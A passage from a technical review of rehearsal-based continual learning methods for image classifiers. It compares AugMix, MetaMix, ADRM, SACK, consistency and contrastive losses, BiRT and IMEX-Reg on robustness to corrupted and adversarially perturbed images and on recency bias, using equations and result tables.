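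A mismatch in image preprocessing could explain much of this. If a network is trained on pixel values in one range and tested on corrupted images in another, every corruption may produce the same near-constant output. AugMix and MetaMix would have avoided this problem if their images were preprocessed differently. This is a guess that the published material doesn't settle. The conference page for *MetaMix* links to the paper and its supplement but not to any code, and there seems to be no independent replication. Until there is one, the fall from 75.6% to 10.6% is a poor estimate of how much corruption hurts DER++. The comparison between AugMix and MetaMix is more useful, because both networks clearly responded to the images and were trained similarly.

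### AugMix

Hendrycks and colleagues designed AugMix in 2020 for ordinary training. It distorts each training image in several random ways, blends the results, and penalises the network if its output changes. Wang and colleagues used nine operations: autocontrast, histogram equalisation, posterising, solarising, rotation, and shears and shifts along each axis. None of these is among the 15 test corruptions, although autocontrast is related to the contrast corruption.

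For each image $x$, the program builds three chains of one to three randomly chosen operations. It blends their outputs with random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that sum to one, then blends the result with the original image:

$$x_{\text{aug}} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x), \qquad x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\,x_{\text{aug}}.$$

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution and $m$ from a beta distribution, both with parameters of 1, so all combinations are equally likely. For example, suppose a pixel has a value of 100 and the three chains change it to 120, 60 and 180. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the blend is 114. If $m = 0.4$, the final value is $0.4\times100 + 0.6\times114 = 108.4$. Blending produces many different images that still resemble the original.

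The program makes two such versions of every image. If $p$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the network's class probabilities for the original and the two versions, and $\bar p$ is their average, the loss is

$$\ell(y, p) + \lambda\,\tfrac{1}{3}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,\bar p) + \mathrm{KL}(p_1\Vert\,\bar p) + \mathrm{KL}(p_2\Vert\,\bar p)\big].$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The bracketed term, divided by three, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all three outputs agree. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the original and one version but 0.3 for the other, with the rest on "dog", the average is 0.7 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.19. Gradient descent then makes the three outputs more similar. This is a stronger form of consistency regularisation than the one in DER++.

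In a continual learner, AugMix alters both the current and the stored images. The network therefore trains on a new version of a stored image at each replay, which should slow memorisation of the buffer. Increasing the buffer from 500 to 3,000 images still raised accuracy with AugMix on Split-CIFAR100-C, from 64.0% to 74.1% when the network was given the task number and from 23.0% to 34.2% when it was not. DER++ alone stayed at chance in both settings.

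RandAugment used the same operations but did much worse than AugMix. This suggests that blending or the consistency loss is needed in addition to distorting images, although the doubts about the DER++ baseline may also apply to RandAugment. Changing the architecture may protect against corruption better than even the best augmentation. In 2021, *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* reported that a vision transformer outperformed the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix on ImageNet-C.

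### MetaMix

AugMix draws its blending weights from the same distributions throughout training. Wang and colleagues argue that this suits a continual learner badly because the best blend may differ between tasks, and a network that replays a small buffer many times could adapt to a fixed set of distortions. MetaMix replaces the random weights with the output of a second network, an LSTM, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. The LSTM has about 20,000 parameters, compared with 11.2 million in the ResNet-18.

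Each training step works as follows:

1. The program draws a batch from the buffer and joins it to the current batch.
2. It gives the LSTM the loss on the stored images, the last-layer features of both batches, and the dot product of the two batches' gradients. A negative dot product means that learning the current images would raise the loss on the stored ones.
3. The LSTM outputs the three chain weights and the weight $m$ of the original image.
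4. The program randomly splits the nine operations into a "pseudo-seen" set of five to seven and a "pseudo-unseen" set with the rest, and makes augmented images with each set.
5. It updates the classifier using the pseudo-seen operations. Then it updates the LSTM three times, using the updated classifier's loss on the pseudo-unseen operations.

If $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, $\phi$ for the LSTM's, and $\mathcal{L}_S$ and $\mathcal{L}_U$ for the losses with pseudo-seen and pseudo-unseen operations, the aim is

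$$\min_\phi\; \mathcal{L}_U\big(\theta^*(\phi), \phi\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_S(\theta,\phi).$$

For example, if the split puts rotation and solarising in the pseudo-unseen set, the classifier trains on blends of the other seven operations. The LSTM then learns which blending weights leave the classifier most stable under rotation and solarising. The next step uses a new split. Holding out operations only loosely imitates the test, in which fog and noise are new to the classifier, because all nine operations are geometric or tonal changes and the classifier trains on each of them in other steps.

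MetaMix improved on AugMix in all six comparisons with 500 stored images:

| Corrupted test set | Setting | AugMix (%) | MetaMix (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-CIFAR10-C | task given | 89.8 | 91.0 | 1.2 |
| Split-CIFAR10-C | class-incremental | 63.4 | 64.0 | 0.6 |
| Split-CIFAR100-C | task given | 64.0 | 66.4 | 2.4 |
| Split-CIFAR100-C | class-incremental | 23.0 | 26.1 | 3.1 |
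| Split-miniImageNet-C | task given | 52.7 | 55.3 | 2.6 |
| Split-miniImageNet-C | class-incremental | 16.9 | 19.0 | 2.2 |

On Split-CIFAR100-C, the standard deviations over the five runs were between 0.5 and 1.0 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains there. The gains on CIFAR-10 are smaller, and the appendix gives no standard deviations for them. On Split-miniImageNet-C, with the task number given, MetaMix was 5.9 points better than AugMix on defocus blur but 1.8 points worse on contrast and 1.6 points worse on pixelation.

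In the appendix ablations, an LSTM trained without the split into pseudo-seen and pseudo-unseen operations reached 65.5% on Split-CIFAR100-C with the task number given, 1.5 points above AugMix. Adding the split gained another 0.9 points. In the class-incremental setting, the corresponding gains were 1.4 and 1.6 points. Replacing the LSTM with a simple network that keeps no internal state lowered accuracy by only about 0.2 points in either setting. Learned blending therefore seems to help a little, but the LSTM's memory of earlier tasks, the reason for choosing it, contributes almost nothing.

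MetaMix also takes about twice as long to train as AugMix (179 seconds per pass over the data, compared with 91), though Wang and colleagues call this slightly more computation. They did not test AugMix with the same training time, for example by having it make more augmented versions of each image, and this simpler change might achieve some of the gain. MetaMix's gain is similar in size to that from local classifier alignment, a quite different method, which raised mean accuracy on CIFAR-100-C by a little over two points in *LCA* (2026).

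The larger problem is that neither method does much about confusion between tasks. The split $J = C - X$ applies to corrupted images as well, if the same networks took both tests. The table compares the two methods with the clean results of Buzzega and colleagues for DER++, also with 500 stored images:

| Network and test images | $C$ (%) | $J$ (%) | $X$ (points) | $X/C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER++, clean CIFAR-10 | 93.9 | 72.7 | 21.2 | 23% |
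| AugMix, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 89.8 | 63.4 | 26.4 | 29% |
| MetaMix, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 91.0 | 64.0 | 27.0 | 30% |
| AugMix, corrupted CIFAR-100 | 64.0 | 23.0 | 41.0 | 64% |
| MetaMix, corrupted CIFAR-100 | 66.4 | 26.1 | 40.4 | 61% |

When choosing only among the classes in an image's own task, the MetaMix network classified about two thirds of corrupted CIFAR-100 images correctly. When choosing among all classes, it assigned 61% of those correctly classified images to a class from another task. Many of these errors also occur on clean images, so even a perfect defence against corruption would not remove them. On CIFAR-10, within-task accuracy on corrupted images was only three points below that of DER++ on clean images, while class-incremental accuracy was almost nine points below the corresponding DER++ figure. Corruption seems to make it harder for the network to place an image in the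 right task, even when it can still distinguish the classes within that task.

### Adversarially altered replay

AugMix and MetaMix distort images without regard to which changes cause the network to make errors. *Adversarially Diversified Rehearsal Memory (ADRM)* (Khan, Rasool and Bouaynaya, 2024) instead uses the network's gradient to perturb stored images, mainly to stop the network from memorising the buffer. At each step, ADRM perturbs a batch of stored images with FGSM, the one-step attack, using an $\varepsilon$ drawn at random between 1/255 and 16/255 for each image. The gradient changes as the network trains, so the same stored image gives a different perturbed image each time. ADRM sorts the perturbed images by whether the network classifies them correctly, and replays a share of both groups alongside the unaltered images. If the network misclassifies a perturbed aeroplane as a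 bird, training on it with the correct label should push the boundary between the two classes away from the stored aeroplane. The images that remain correctly classified mainly add variety.

The experiments trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 in the class-incremental setting with 1,024 stored images. The strongest rival on clean images was MEMO, which adds new specialised layers for each task. Clean accuracies, in per cent, were as follows:

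| Method | Nine tasks | Five tasks | Two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rehearsal | 67.6 | 76.0 | 80.3 |
| ADRM, 10% of perturbed images | 74.8 | 80.6 | 84.0 |
| ADRM, 100% of perturbed images | 65.4 | 76.2 | 82.9 |
| MEMO | 80.6 | 85.9 | 87.8 |

Khan and colleagues found that ADRM had the highest average accuracy on 15 of the 19 corruption types. Its advantage over plain rehearsal is weak evidence of robustness, because its accuracy on clean images was also four to seven points higher. Less forgetting may have raised both accuracies, as in the invented example. The comparison with MEMO is better evidence. MEMO was four to six points more accurate than ADRM on clean images but less accurate on most of the corrupted ones, so clean accuracy can't explain ADRM's lead.

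The size of that lead is unclear because the study shows the corruption results only as curves and gives no average over types. In a count of wins, a half-point lead counts as much as a 20-point lead, and the 19 types aren't independent, since four are kinds of noise and five are kinds of blur. The ordinary augmentation in these experiments also included changes in brightness and contrast, so the networks had been trained on changes like those two corruptions.

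Perturbing more of the memory didn't improve accuracy on clean images. In the nine-task sequence, using all of the perturbed images instead of a tenth lowered ADRM's accuracy by 9.4 points, to below that of plain rehearsal. A strong perturbation may change a stored image so much that it no longer represents its class well, and the buffer has few other images to compensate.

Another reason for caution is that *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022) found that adversarially trained networks performed badly on weather corruptions such as fog. FGSM changes every pixel by a small amount, so its perturbed images look more like noisy photographs than foggy ones. Khan and colleagues name two examples among ADRM's 15 wins, Gaussian noise and impulse noise. The comparison in the *MetaMix* experiments adds little, because DER++ stayed at chance on every corruption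 with or without adversarial training.

### Rehearsing robust features

The same group had earlier tried a more radical change, which was to remove fragile features from the images before training. The idea comes from work in 2019 by Ilyas, Santurkar and other researchers on why adversarial perturbations succeed. Take two classes with labels $y = -1$ and $y = +1$, and let a feature $f$ turn an image into a number. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

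$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

The outline of an aeroplane's wing is probably robust in this sense. A faint texture common in photographs of aeroplanes can be useful but not robust, because a tiny change to each pixel can reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues made a "robust" version of CIFAR-10 by replacing each image with one optimised to produce the same features in an adversarially trained network. They also made a version with mostly non-robust features.

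Khan, Bouaynaya and Rasool (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, trained wide residual networks on these datasets in nine tasks, starting with two classes and adding one at a time. They combined different training sets and buffers:

| Training images | Images in the buffer | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ordinary | 88.2 |
| Ordinary | half ordinary, half robust | 86.0 |
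| Robust | half ordinary, half robust | 83.1 |
| Ordinary | half ordinary, half non-robust | 82.7 |
| Non-robust | half ordinary, half non-robust | 80.4 |

The network trained on robust images was the most accurate on 12 of the 19 corruption types, even though it lost five points on clean images, so better clean accuracy can't explain its lead on those 12. The two networks trained with non-robust images were the least accurate on all 19.

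The network trained on ordinary images with some robust images in the buffer is the most relevant to rehearsal, since a learner could adopt that change without altering the incoming data. However, the paper contradicts itself about how this network performed. In one sentence, it ranks the network both below and above the ordinary network under corruption, and it later reports that the network did better on 12 corruption types. The curves come without summary figures that could resolve the contradiction.

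The buffer held 16,000 images, about a third of the CIFAR-10 training set, so the experiment is weak evidence about learners that store only a few hundred. Making the robust images also required a network already trained on all ten classes, which a real continual learner would not have. Through that network, images of earlier classes could give the learner information about later ones.

Khan, Bouaynaya and Rasool (2024), in *Brain-Inspired Continual Learning*, try to remove this dependence. Their method, Robust Rehearsal, uses the learner's own network to distil the important features of each task into its stored samples. After each new task, it distils the older samples again because the network's features have changed. They report less forgetting than the corresponding baselines on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of helicopter images. That makes the approach more practical, but reduced forgetting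 would raise accuracy on corrupted images even if the distilled samples did not improve robustness.

### Changing the order of new images

A learner may also become more robust without having its images distorted. *Sequentially Acquiring Concept Knowledge to Guide Continual Learning* (Kundargi, Thopalli and Gokhale, 2026) describes SACK, a method that changes how often the network sees each new class but not the contents of the buffer.

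Before each task, a language model lists visual concepts for the new classes, such as "thick coat" and "round ears" for a bear. A separate tool, CLIP-Dissect, labels the units in the classifier's last layer with the concepts that they respond to. SACK compares the two lists using text embeddings, and gives each new class $y$ a weight $w_y$ that is higher when its concepts resemble those the network already has. The probability of sampling class $y$ in pass $g$ of $G$ is then

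$$p_g(y) = (1-\lambda_g)\,\frac{w_y}{\sum_{y'} w_{y'}} + \lambda_g\,\frac{1}{n}, \qquad \lambda_g = \frac{g-1}{G-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of new classes. With two new classes and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the first pass draws them in a ratio of 60 to 40, the middle of training in a ratio of 55 to 45, and the last pass equally. The network thus begins with more images of familiar-looking classes.

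Kundargi and colleagues tested iCaRL with and without SACK on CIFAR-100, split into ten class-incremental tasks, under three corruptions (contrast, frost and JPEG compression) at severities 1, 3 and 5. At severities 1 and 3, iCaRL with SACK was often three to five points more accurate than iCaRL alone, but the two were about equal at severity 5. These gaps are also evidence against the flat DER++ figures, because two networks guessing among up to 100 classes could hardly differ by that much.

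Some of SACK's advantage on corrupted images comes from better clean accuracy, which rose from 49.35% to 50.50%, measured after the last task. A proportional rise in accuracy on corrupted images would have been about one point or less. The rest of the three-to-five-point gain could be real robustness, but that gain covers most stages of the sequence, while the clean gain of 1.15 points is for the end. SACK may have had a larger clean advantage earlier. A fair test would report the ratio $r$ for both networks after each task.

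The results may converge at severity 5 because the strongest corruptions remove most of the information in an image, which would shrink the differences between any methods. But a robust method would be most valuable at severity 5, and SACK adds nothing there. The test covered only iCaRL and three of the 15 standard corruptions, none of them noise or blur, so it is at best weak evidence that the order of training images improves robustness.

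## Do consistency and contrastive losses reduce bias and fragility together?

Logit corrections target recency bias, and methods like AugMix target corruptions. In a series of papers, researchers at the company NavInfo Europe and Eindhoven University of Technology have proposed methods to address both problems. These methods add a consistency loss, a contrastive loss or both to rehearsal. The researchers report less recency bias, higher accuracy on corrupted images and, in some papers, higher accuracy under adversarial attack.

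Fog, adversarial perturbations and training on new classes all change a network's outputs for old images, so a network that has learned to keep its outputs steady might plausibly resist all three. However, consistency and contrastive losses mostly compare outputs at different points in training, on images that are at most cropped, flipped or recoloured. These images include no fog or worst-case perturbations, so any robustness to those would be a side effect.

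### Consistency with stored logits

Bhat, Zonooz and Arani (2022), in *Consistency Is the Key to Further Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, compared ten consistency losses in one framework. As in DER++, the buffer keeps the logits $z$ that the network gave an image at the moment of storage. Training penalises the distance $D$ between these and the present logits $\hat z$:

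$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ER}} + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\mathcal{M}}\big[D(\hat z, z)\big].$$

Four of the ten losses are ordinary distances. $L_1$ sums the absolute differences between the two outputs, $L_2$ is the straight-line distance, $L_\infty$ is the largest difference, and using mean squared error makes the method essentially DER++. KL divergence and mutual information compare the outputs after softmax. The other four (SimCLR, BYOL, DINO and Barlow Twins) come from self-supervised learning, and most of them require only that the two outputs be similar.

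Suppose an image was stored in the buffer with logits of 3, 1 and 0, and the network now outputs 2, 1 and 4 for it. The third class belongs to the newest task. The $L_1$ distance between the old and new logits is 5, and the $L_\infty$ distance is 4, all of it from the third class. Bhat and colleagues suspect that $L_\infty$ does well because the largest difference usually lies in the logits of the current task or of the image's own task.

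The accuracy results are for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C, with 500 stored images. The clearest bias figures come from TinyImageNet split into ten tasks, where an unbiased network would give the last task an average probability of about 0.10. The two ratios in the table are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Loss added to rehearsal | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) | $r$ | $r$ after subtracting chance | Last-task probability, TinyImageNet |
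|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | 18.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.950 |
| KL divergence | 70.5 | 21.7 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.946 |
| Mutual information | 71.0 | 23.1 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.942 |
| DINO | 72.1 | 25.4 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.737 |
| SimCLR | 74.3 | 21.9 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.708 |
| $L_2$ | 73.0 | 25.3 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.494 |
| Mean squared error | 73.6 | 22.5 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.384 |
| Barlow Twins | 73.2 | 21.2 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.280 |
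| BYOL | 73.6 | 22.4 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.267 |
| $L_\infty$ | 73.8 | 22.6 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.205 |
| $L_1$ | 74.4 | 22.5 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.176 |

All ten losses raised accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. Most of them barely changed $r$, the share of clean accuracy that remains under corruption, so most of the gain on corrupted images comes from reduced forgetting. After subtracting the 10% accuracy expected from guessing, $r$ improves somewhat more, from 0.16 to about 0.20 for most losses and to about 0.25 for $L_2$ and DINO. Consistency may therefore add a little real robustness.

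The table does not show that the least biased networks are the most robust. DINO performed best under corruption, but networks trained with it assigned 74% of the probability to the last task on TinyImageNet. $L_1$ removed nearly all of the bias but was only average under corruption. Across the ten losses, the rank correlation between low bias and corruption accuracy is about −0.1. This is a rough check, because the bias and corruption results come from different datasets.

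The corruption accuracies are also oddly low. Plain rehearsal scored 25.3% after a change in brightness, less than half its clean accuracy. The baseline in *Learn, Unlearn and Relearn* averaged 68%, though it had less to forget. A mismatch in image preprocessing, like the one suspected in the *MetaMix* results, could have lowered all the corruption accuracies.

Bhat and colleagues also tried giving the stored images more weight as an alternative to a consistency loss. On CIFAR-10, they multiplied the rehearsal term by 2, 5 and 10. The average probability of the last task was 0.46 with the ordinary weight and 0.53, 0.46 and 0.49, respectively, with the larger ones, while an even split across tasks would give 0.2. Accuracy fell from 62.7% to 47.6% at the largest weight.

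This result is surprising if class frequency causes the bias. With 32 current and 32 stored images per batch, a tenfold weight on the stored images should reduce the frequency offset at the end of the fifth task from $\ln 6 \approx 1.8$ to $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.4$. Memorisation of the stored images would explain why the bias stayed, because their loss would be near zero even after multiplying it by ten. Stored logits avoid the problem because the network can classify an image perfectly while its outputs are still far from the stored logits.

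The altered-logit experiments of Deng and colleagues showed that the consistency loss in DER++ has two separable effects, limiting recency bias and improving accuracy within tasks. Either effect could account for the small gain under corruption.

### A running average of the weights

Stored logits record the network at one moment, often early in training. An EMA copy provides a target that keeps improving. At each step, with probability $\gamma$, the program moves the copy's weights $\theta'$ slightly towards the trained weights $\theta$:

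$$\theta' \leftarrow \eta\,\theta' + (1-\eta)\,\theta.$$

The copy's present logits on stored images then replace $z$ in the consistency loss. The copy usually also makes the predictions at test time.

The two rates determine how much of the average comes from earlier weights. For IMEX-Reg on five-task CIFAR-100 with 200 stored images, Bhat and colleagues set $\eta = 0.999$ and $\gamma = 0.08$. Fifty passes over 10,000 images in batches of 32 take about 15,650 steps, so the copy gets about 1,250 updates per task. At the end of training, $0.999^{1250} \approx 29\%$ of the average comes from weights that predate the last task. Those weights were not trained on the newest classes, which should make the copy less likely to predict them. On CIFAR-10 they set $\gamma = 0.4$, and the same calculation gives 0.2%. Any reduction in bias there must come from the consistency loss or from averaging over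 the last task's own training.

CLS-ER (Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz, 2022) keeps two such copies that average over different spans of training. *Sparse Coding in a Dual Memory System for Lifelong Learning*, by Sarfraz, Arani and Zonooz, presents SCoMMER, which keeps one copy and adds sparse activations, so that each layer passes on only the outputs of the filters that respond most strongly to an image. A dropout rule also makes images of the same class more likely to use the same filters. Together, these should reduce interference between tasks.

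Sarfraz and colleagues plotted the final accuracy on each CIFAR-10 task with 200 stored images:

| Network | Task 1 (%) | Task 2 (%) | Task 3 (%) | Task 4 (%) | Task 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 15.8 | 15.1 | 36.0 | 73.8 | 98.2 |
| DER++ | 58.4 | 29.5 | 67.5 | 81.1 | 95.7 |
| CLS-ER | 69.2 | 41.5 | 76.8 | 83.3 | 41.1 |
| SCoMMER, trained weights | 47.4 | 45.0 | 55.5 | 70.0 | 94.9 |
| SCoMMER, EMA copy | 70.0 | 52.0 | 60.8 | 79.2 | 86.5 |

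The two SCoMMER rows come from the same training, so they differ only because one was tested with the averaged weights. This raised accuracy on the first task by 22.6 points and lowered it on the fifth by 8.4. CLS-ER shifted much further towards older tasks and classified only 41.1% of the newest task's images correctly, which Sarfraz and colleagues attribute to the slow updates of its stable copy. The five CLS-ER accuracies average 62.4%, below the 66.4% for DER++ in the same figure, although DER++ is more biased towards recent tasks.

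The EMA copy also accounts for most of SCoMMER's accuracy gain over rehearsal alone. Rehearsal alone reached 44.8%. Adding only sparse activations raised this to 49.4%, while adding only the EMA copy raised it to 61.9%. Adding both gave 67.4%, and the dropout rule raised accuracy further to 69.2%. Sarfraz and colleagues report no corruption or attack tests, so these experiments are evidence only about bias.

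*Dual Cognitive Architecture* (Gowda, Zonooz and Arani, 2023) tests CLS-ER on corrupted images. Its own method, DUCA, has one EMA copy and a second trained network that sees only object outlines, which an edge filter extracts from each image. A loss pulls the outputs of the ordinary network and the outline network together. The reasoning is that convolutional networks rely too much on texture, which noise and blur easily destroy.

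On CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images, CLS-ER was less biased than DER++, and DUCA had the most even task probabilities. Under 15 corruptions, the accuracy of ER, DER++ and CLS-ER fell quickly as severity increased, while DUCA's stayed fairly stable. This stability is better evidence of robustness than a high average, because higher clean accuracy alone could raise DUCA's whole curve but would not flatten it. CLS-ER's rapid decline suggests that it became less biased without becoming much more robust.

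The outlines are a natural explanation for DUCA's stability, but Gowda and colleagues did not repeat the corruption test without the outline network. On clean CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 69.2% without that network and 70.0% with it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The network helped more on their new dataset, DN4IL, where it raised accuracy from 39.8% to 44.2%. DN4IL presents the same 100 classes successively as photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick drawings.

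Small differences between these methods deserve little weight. For CLS-ER on CIFAR-100 with 200 stored images, Sarfraz and colleagues report 35.2%, while Gowda and colleagues, who searched for new settings, report 43.8%. That gap is larger than most improvements either paper reports over CLS-ER.

### Noise on replayed representations

*BiRT* (Jeeveswaran, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) combines an EMA copy with deliberate noise. It is a vision transformer whose first layers stay fixed after the first task, and its buffer stores the outputs of those layers instead of images. This saves memory when images are large, but cropping and flipping don't work on stored representations, so the later layers memorise them easily.

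BiRT therefore disturbs the replay in four ways, each applied at random. It blends pairs of stored representations and their labels,

$$\tilde r = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) r_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j,$$

adds Gaussian noise to the attention weights, gives a few stored examples a random label, and adds Gaussian noise to the EMA copy's logits before the network has to match them. The baseline is DyTox, a transformer that replays images and adds a new output layer for each task. Both methods end every task with 20 passes of balanced fine-tuning.

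On ten-task CIFAR-100 with 500 stored examples, BiRT reached a final accuracy of 50.2%, compared with 34.5% for DyTox. Its accuracy was also much more even across tasks. DyTox classified 27.6% of the first task's images correctly and 84.5% of the last task's, while BiRT classified 57.8% and 48.3% correctly.

Part of this evenness came from BiRT learning the newest task less well. Averaged over the ten tasks, accuracy on a task immediately after training on it was 86.1% for DyTox and 66.4% for BiRT. At the end of the sequence, accuracy on the nine older tasks averaged 29.7% for DyTox and 50.5% for BiRT. The drop was about 40 points smaller for BiRT, but roughly half of that improvement came from starting lower. The trade-off was larger on TinyImageNet, where DyTox finished with 3.4% on the first task and 78.7% on the last, and BiRT with 30.1% and 30.0%. Fixing the first layers after one task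 probably contributes to this trade-off, along with the consistency loss.

Jeeveswaran and colleagues published full numbers for their robustness tests, so these can be compared with clean accuracy. The figures in brackets are the share of clean accuracy each network kept.

| Network | Clean (%) | 19 corruptions (%) | Attack, strength 4 (%) | Attack, strength 8 (%) | Attack, strength 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
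| DyTox | 35.3 | 21.1 (0.60) | 27.9 (0.79) | 19.2 (0.54) | 7.0 (0.20) |
| BiRT without noise | 47.5 | 21.8 (0.46) | 36.5 (0.77) | 26.2 (0.55) | 9.5 (0.20) |
| BiRT | 50.3 | 25.8 (0.51) | 39.0 (0.77) | 27.4 (0.54) | 10.1 (0.20) |

Under attack, BiRT and DyTox kept almost identical shares of their clean accuracy. BiRT classified more perturbed images correctly than DyTox because it classified more clean images correctly, and there is no sign that it was otherwise more resistant. Adding noise to the replay did not change the share.

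The corruption results are worse for BiRT. Without the noise, it was 12 points more accurate than DyTox on clean images but less than one point more accurate on corrupted ones. The noise raised BiRT's accuracy by about three points on clean images and four on corrupted ones, which looks like a real but modest gain in robustness. Even so, BiRT kept a smaller share of its accuracy on corrupted images than DyTox, which was much more biased.

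The comparison may be slightly unfair to BiRT. Most of DyTox's correct predictions are for classes from recent tasks, which it has learned well and favours when an image is unclear. It may therefore classify a foggy image from the newest task correctly partly because of this bias. BiRT's correct predictions include many for old classes, which the network probably separates by narrower margins. Corruption accuracies for each task would show whether the comparison is unfair, but the published figures are averages over all tasks.

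Related methods apply consistency to the parts of an image that a network relies on. *Remembering for the Right Reasons*, from 2020, stores a saliency map with each replayed image and penalises the network if the map later changes. Jeeveswaran and colleagues show examples in which BiRT's attention stays on the main object after ten tasks while DyTox's drifts away. These examples are consistent with reduced forgetting, but they are few and use clean images, so we can't infer from them how either model handles fog or adversarial attacks.

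### A contrastive stage before classification

Unlike cross-entropy, which compares an image with classes, a contrastive loss compares images with each other. It pulls together the feature vectors of two views of the same image, or of images with the same label, and pushes other vectors away. This is meant to produce features that are useful beyond the current task.

*Task Agnostic Representation Consolidation* (Bhat, Zonooz and Arani, 2022) introduces TARC, which splits the training on each task into two stages. The first stage takes up 90% of the passes and uses a contrastive loss over current and stored images. The second stage trains the classifier with cross-entropy while the network also learns to predict how far each image has been rotated. On CIFAR-10 with 500 stored images, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 67.4%, and the task probabilities became more even. With 5,120 stored images, TARC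 was slightly worse than plain rehearsal.

This study is unusual in adjusting its corruption results for clean accuracy. Average error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 84.2% with plain rehearsal to 61.5% with TARC, and the difference between corrupted and clean error fell from 46.2 to 28.9 points. Under corruption, TARC kept 57% of its clean accuracy, compared with only 25% for plain rehearsal. No other method here with published figures raised this share over its baseline by nearly as much, and reduced forgetting alone can't explain the rise.

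However, the contrastive stage also uses random colour distortion in training, while the usual rehearsal baseline uses only crops and flips. Several of the 19 corruptions, such as brightness, contrast and saturation, are changes of this kind. Plain rehearsal scored 15.8% on the corrupted images, which is low enough to suggest that they may also have had the wrong preprocessing, and colour distortion might protect against that too. The right comparison would have been plain rehearsal with the same colour distortion.

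The fall in bias could also come from less training on new classes. The classifier gets a tenth of the usual amount because 90% of the passes go to the contrastive loss. Bhat and colleagues themselves suggest that the bias falls because the network spends less time fitting the current task.

### IMEX-Reg: matching two similarity structures

IMEX-Reg combines consistency, an EMA copy and a contrastive loss. The classifier and a contrastive head share one feature extractor, and the EMA copy supplies consistency targets for both. For image $i$, the head produces a vector $z_i$ of length one. With $P(i)$ for the other images of the same class in the batch and $\tau$ for a temperature, the contrastive loss is

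$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \sum_i \frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\Big[\frac{z_i\cdot z_p}{\tau} - \ln\sum_{n\ne i} e^{z_i\cdot z_n/\tau}\Big].$$

The new part of the method is a loss that makes the classifier copy the head's similarity structure. A small network turns the classifier's outputs into vectors $c_i$, also of length one. The program computes the similarity of every pair of images in the batch twice, once with each set of vectors, and penalises the difference:

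$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ecr}} = \frac{1}{b^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(z_i\cdot z_j - c_i\cdot c_j\big)^2,$$

where $b$ is the number of images. Suppose a batch holds two cats and a ship. The head gives the cats a similarity of 0.9 and each cat and the ship 0.1, while the classifier's vectors give 0.6 and 0.5. The loss is $2(0.3^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^2)/9 \approx 0.09$, and reducing it moves the classifier's vectors for the cats together and the ship's away. Gradients from this loss do not reach the head's similarities, so the classifier has to adapt to the head and not the reverse.

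Bhat and colleagues added the components one at a time on five-task CIFAR-100 with 200 stored images:

| Components | Class-incremental accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rehearsal | 21.4 | |
| + consistency with stored logits | 29.6 | 8.2 |
| + EMA copy in place of stored logits | 43.4 | 13.8 |
| + contrastive loss | 46.9 | 3.5 |
| + matching of similarity structure | 48.5 | 1.7 |

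Consistency and the EMA copy account for 22 of the 27 points. The EMA copy both provides the targets during training and makes the predictions at test time, and the ablation doesn't separate the effects of these two roles. The full method takes 1.57 times as long to train as DER++.

The same study lists task-incremental accuracy, so the split $J = C - X$ divides the gain into better classification within tasks and fewer cross-task errors:

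| Method | $C$ (%) | $J$ (%) | $X$ (points) | $X/C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 61.4 | 21.4 | 40.0 | 65% |
| DER++ | 62.5 | 29.6 | 32.9 | 53% |
| ER-ACE | 63.1 | 35.2 | 27.9 | 44% |
| CLS-ER | 73.5 | 43.8 | 29.7 | 40% |
| OCDNet | 73.5 | 44.3 | 29.2 | 40% |
| IMEX-Reg | 75.6 | 48.5 | 27.1 | 36% |

Within-task accuracy was 61.4% with plain rehearsal and 75.6% with IMEX-Reg. About 14 points of the 27-point gain therefore come from better classification within tasks, and the other 13 from fewer cross-task errors. ER-ACE changes only which classes compete in the softmax. It removed nearly as many cross-task errors as IMEX-Reg but hardly improved classification within tasks, whereas the three methods with an EMA copy reduced cross-task errors and also improved within-task accuracy.

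### How robust is IMEX-Reg?

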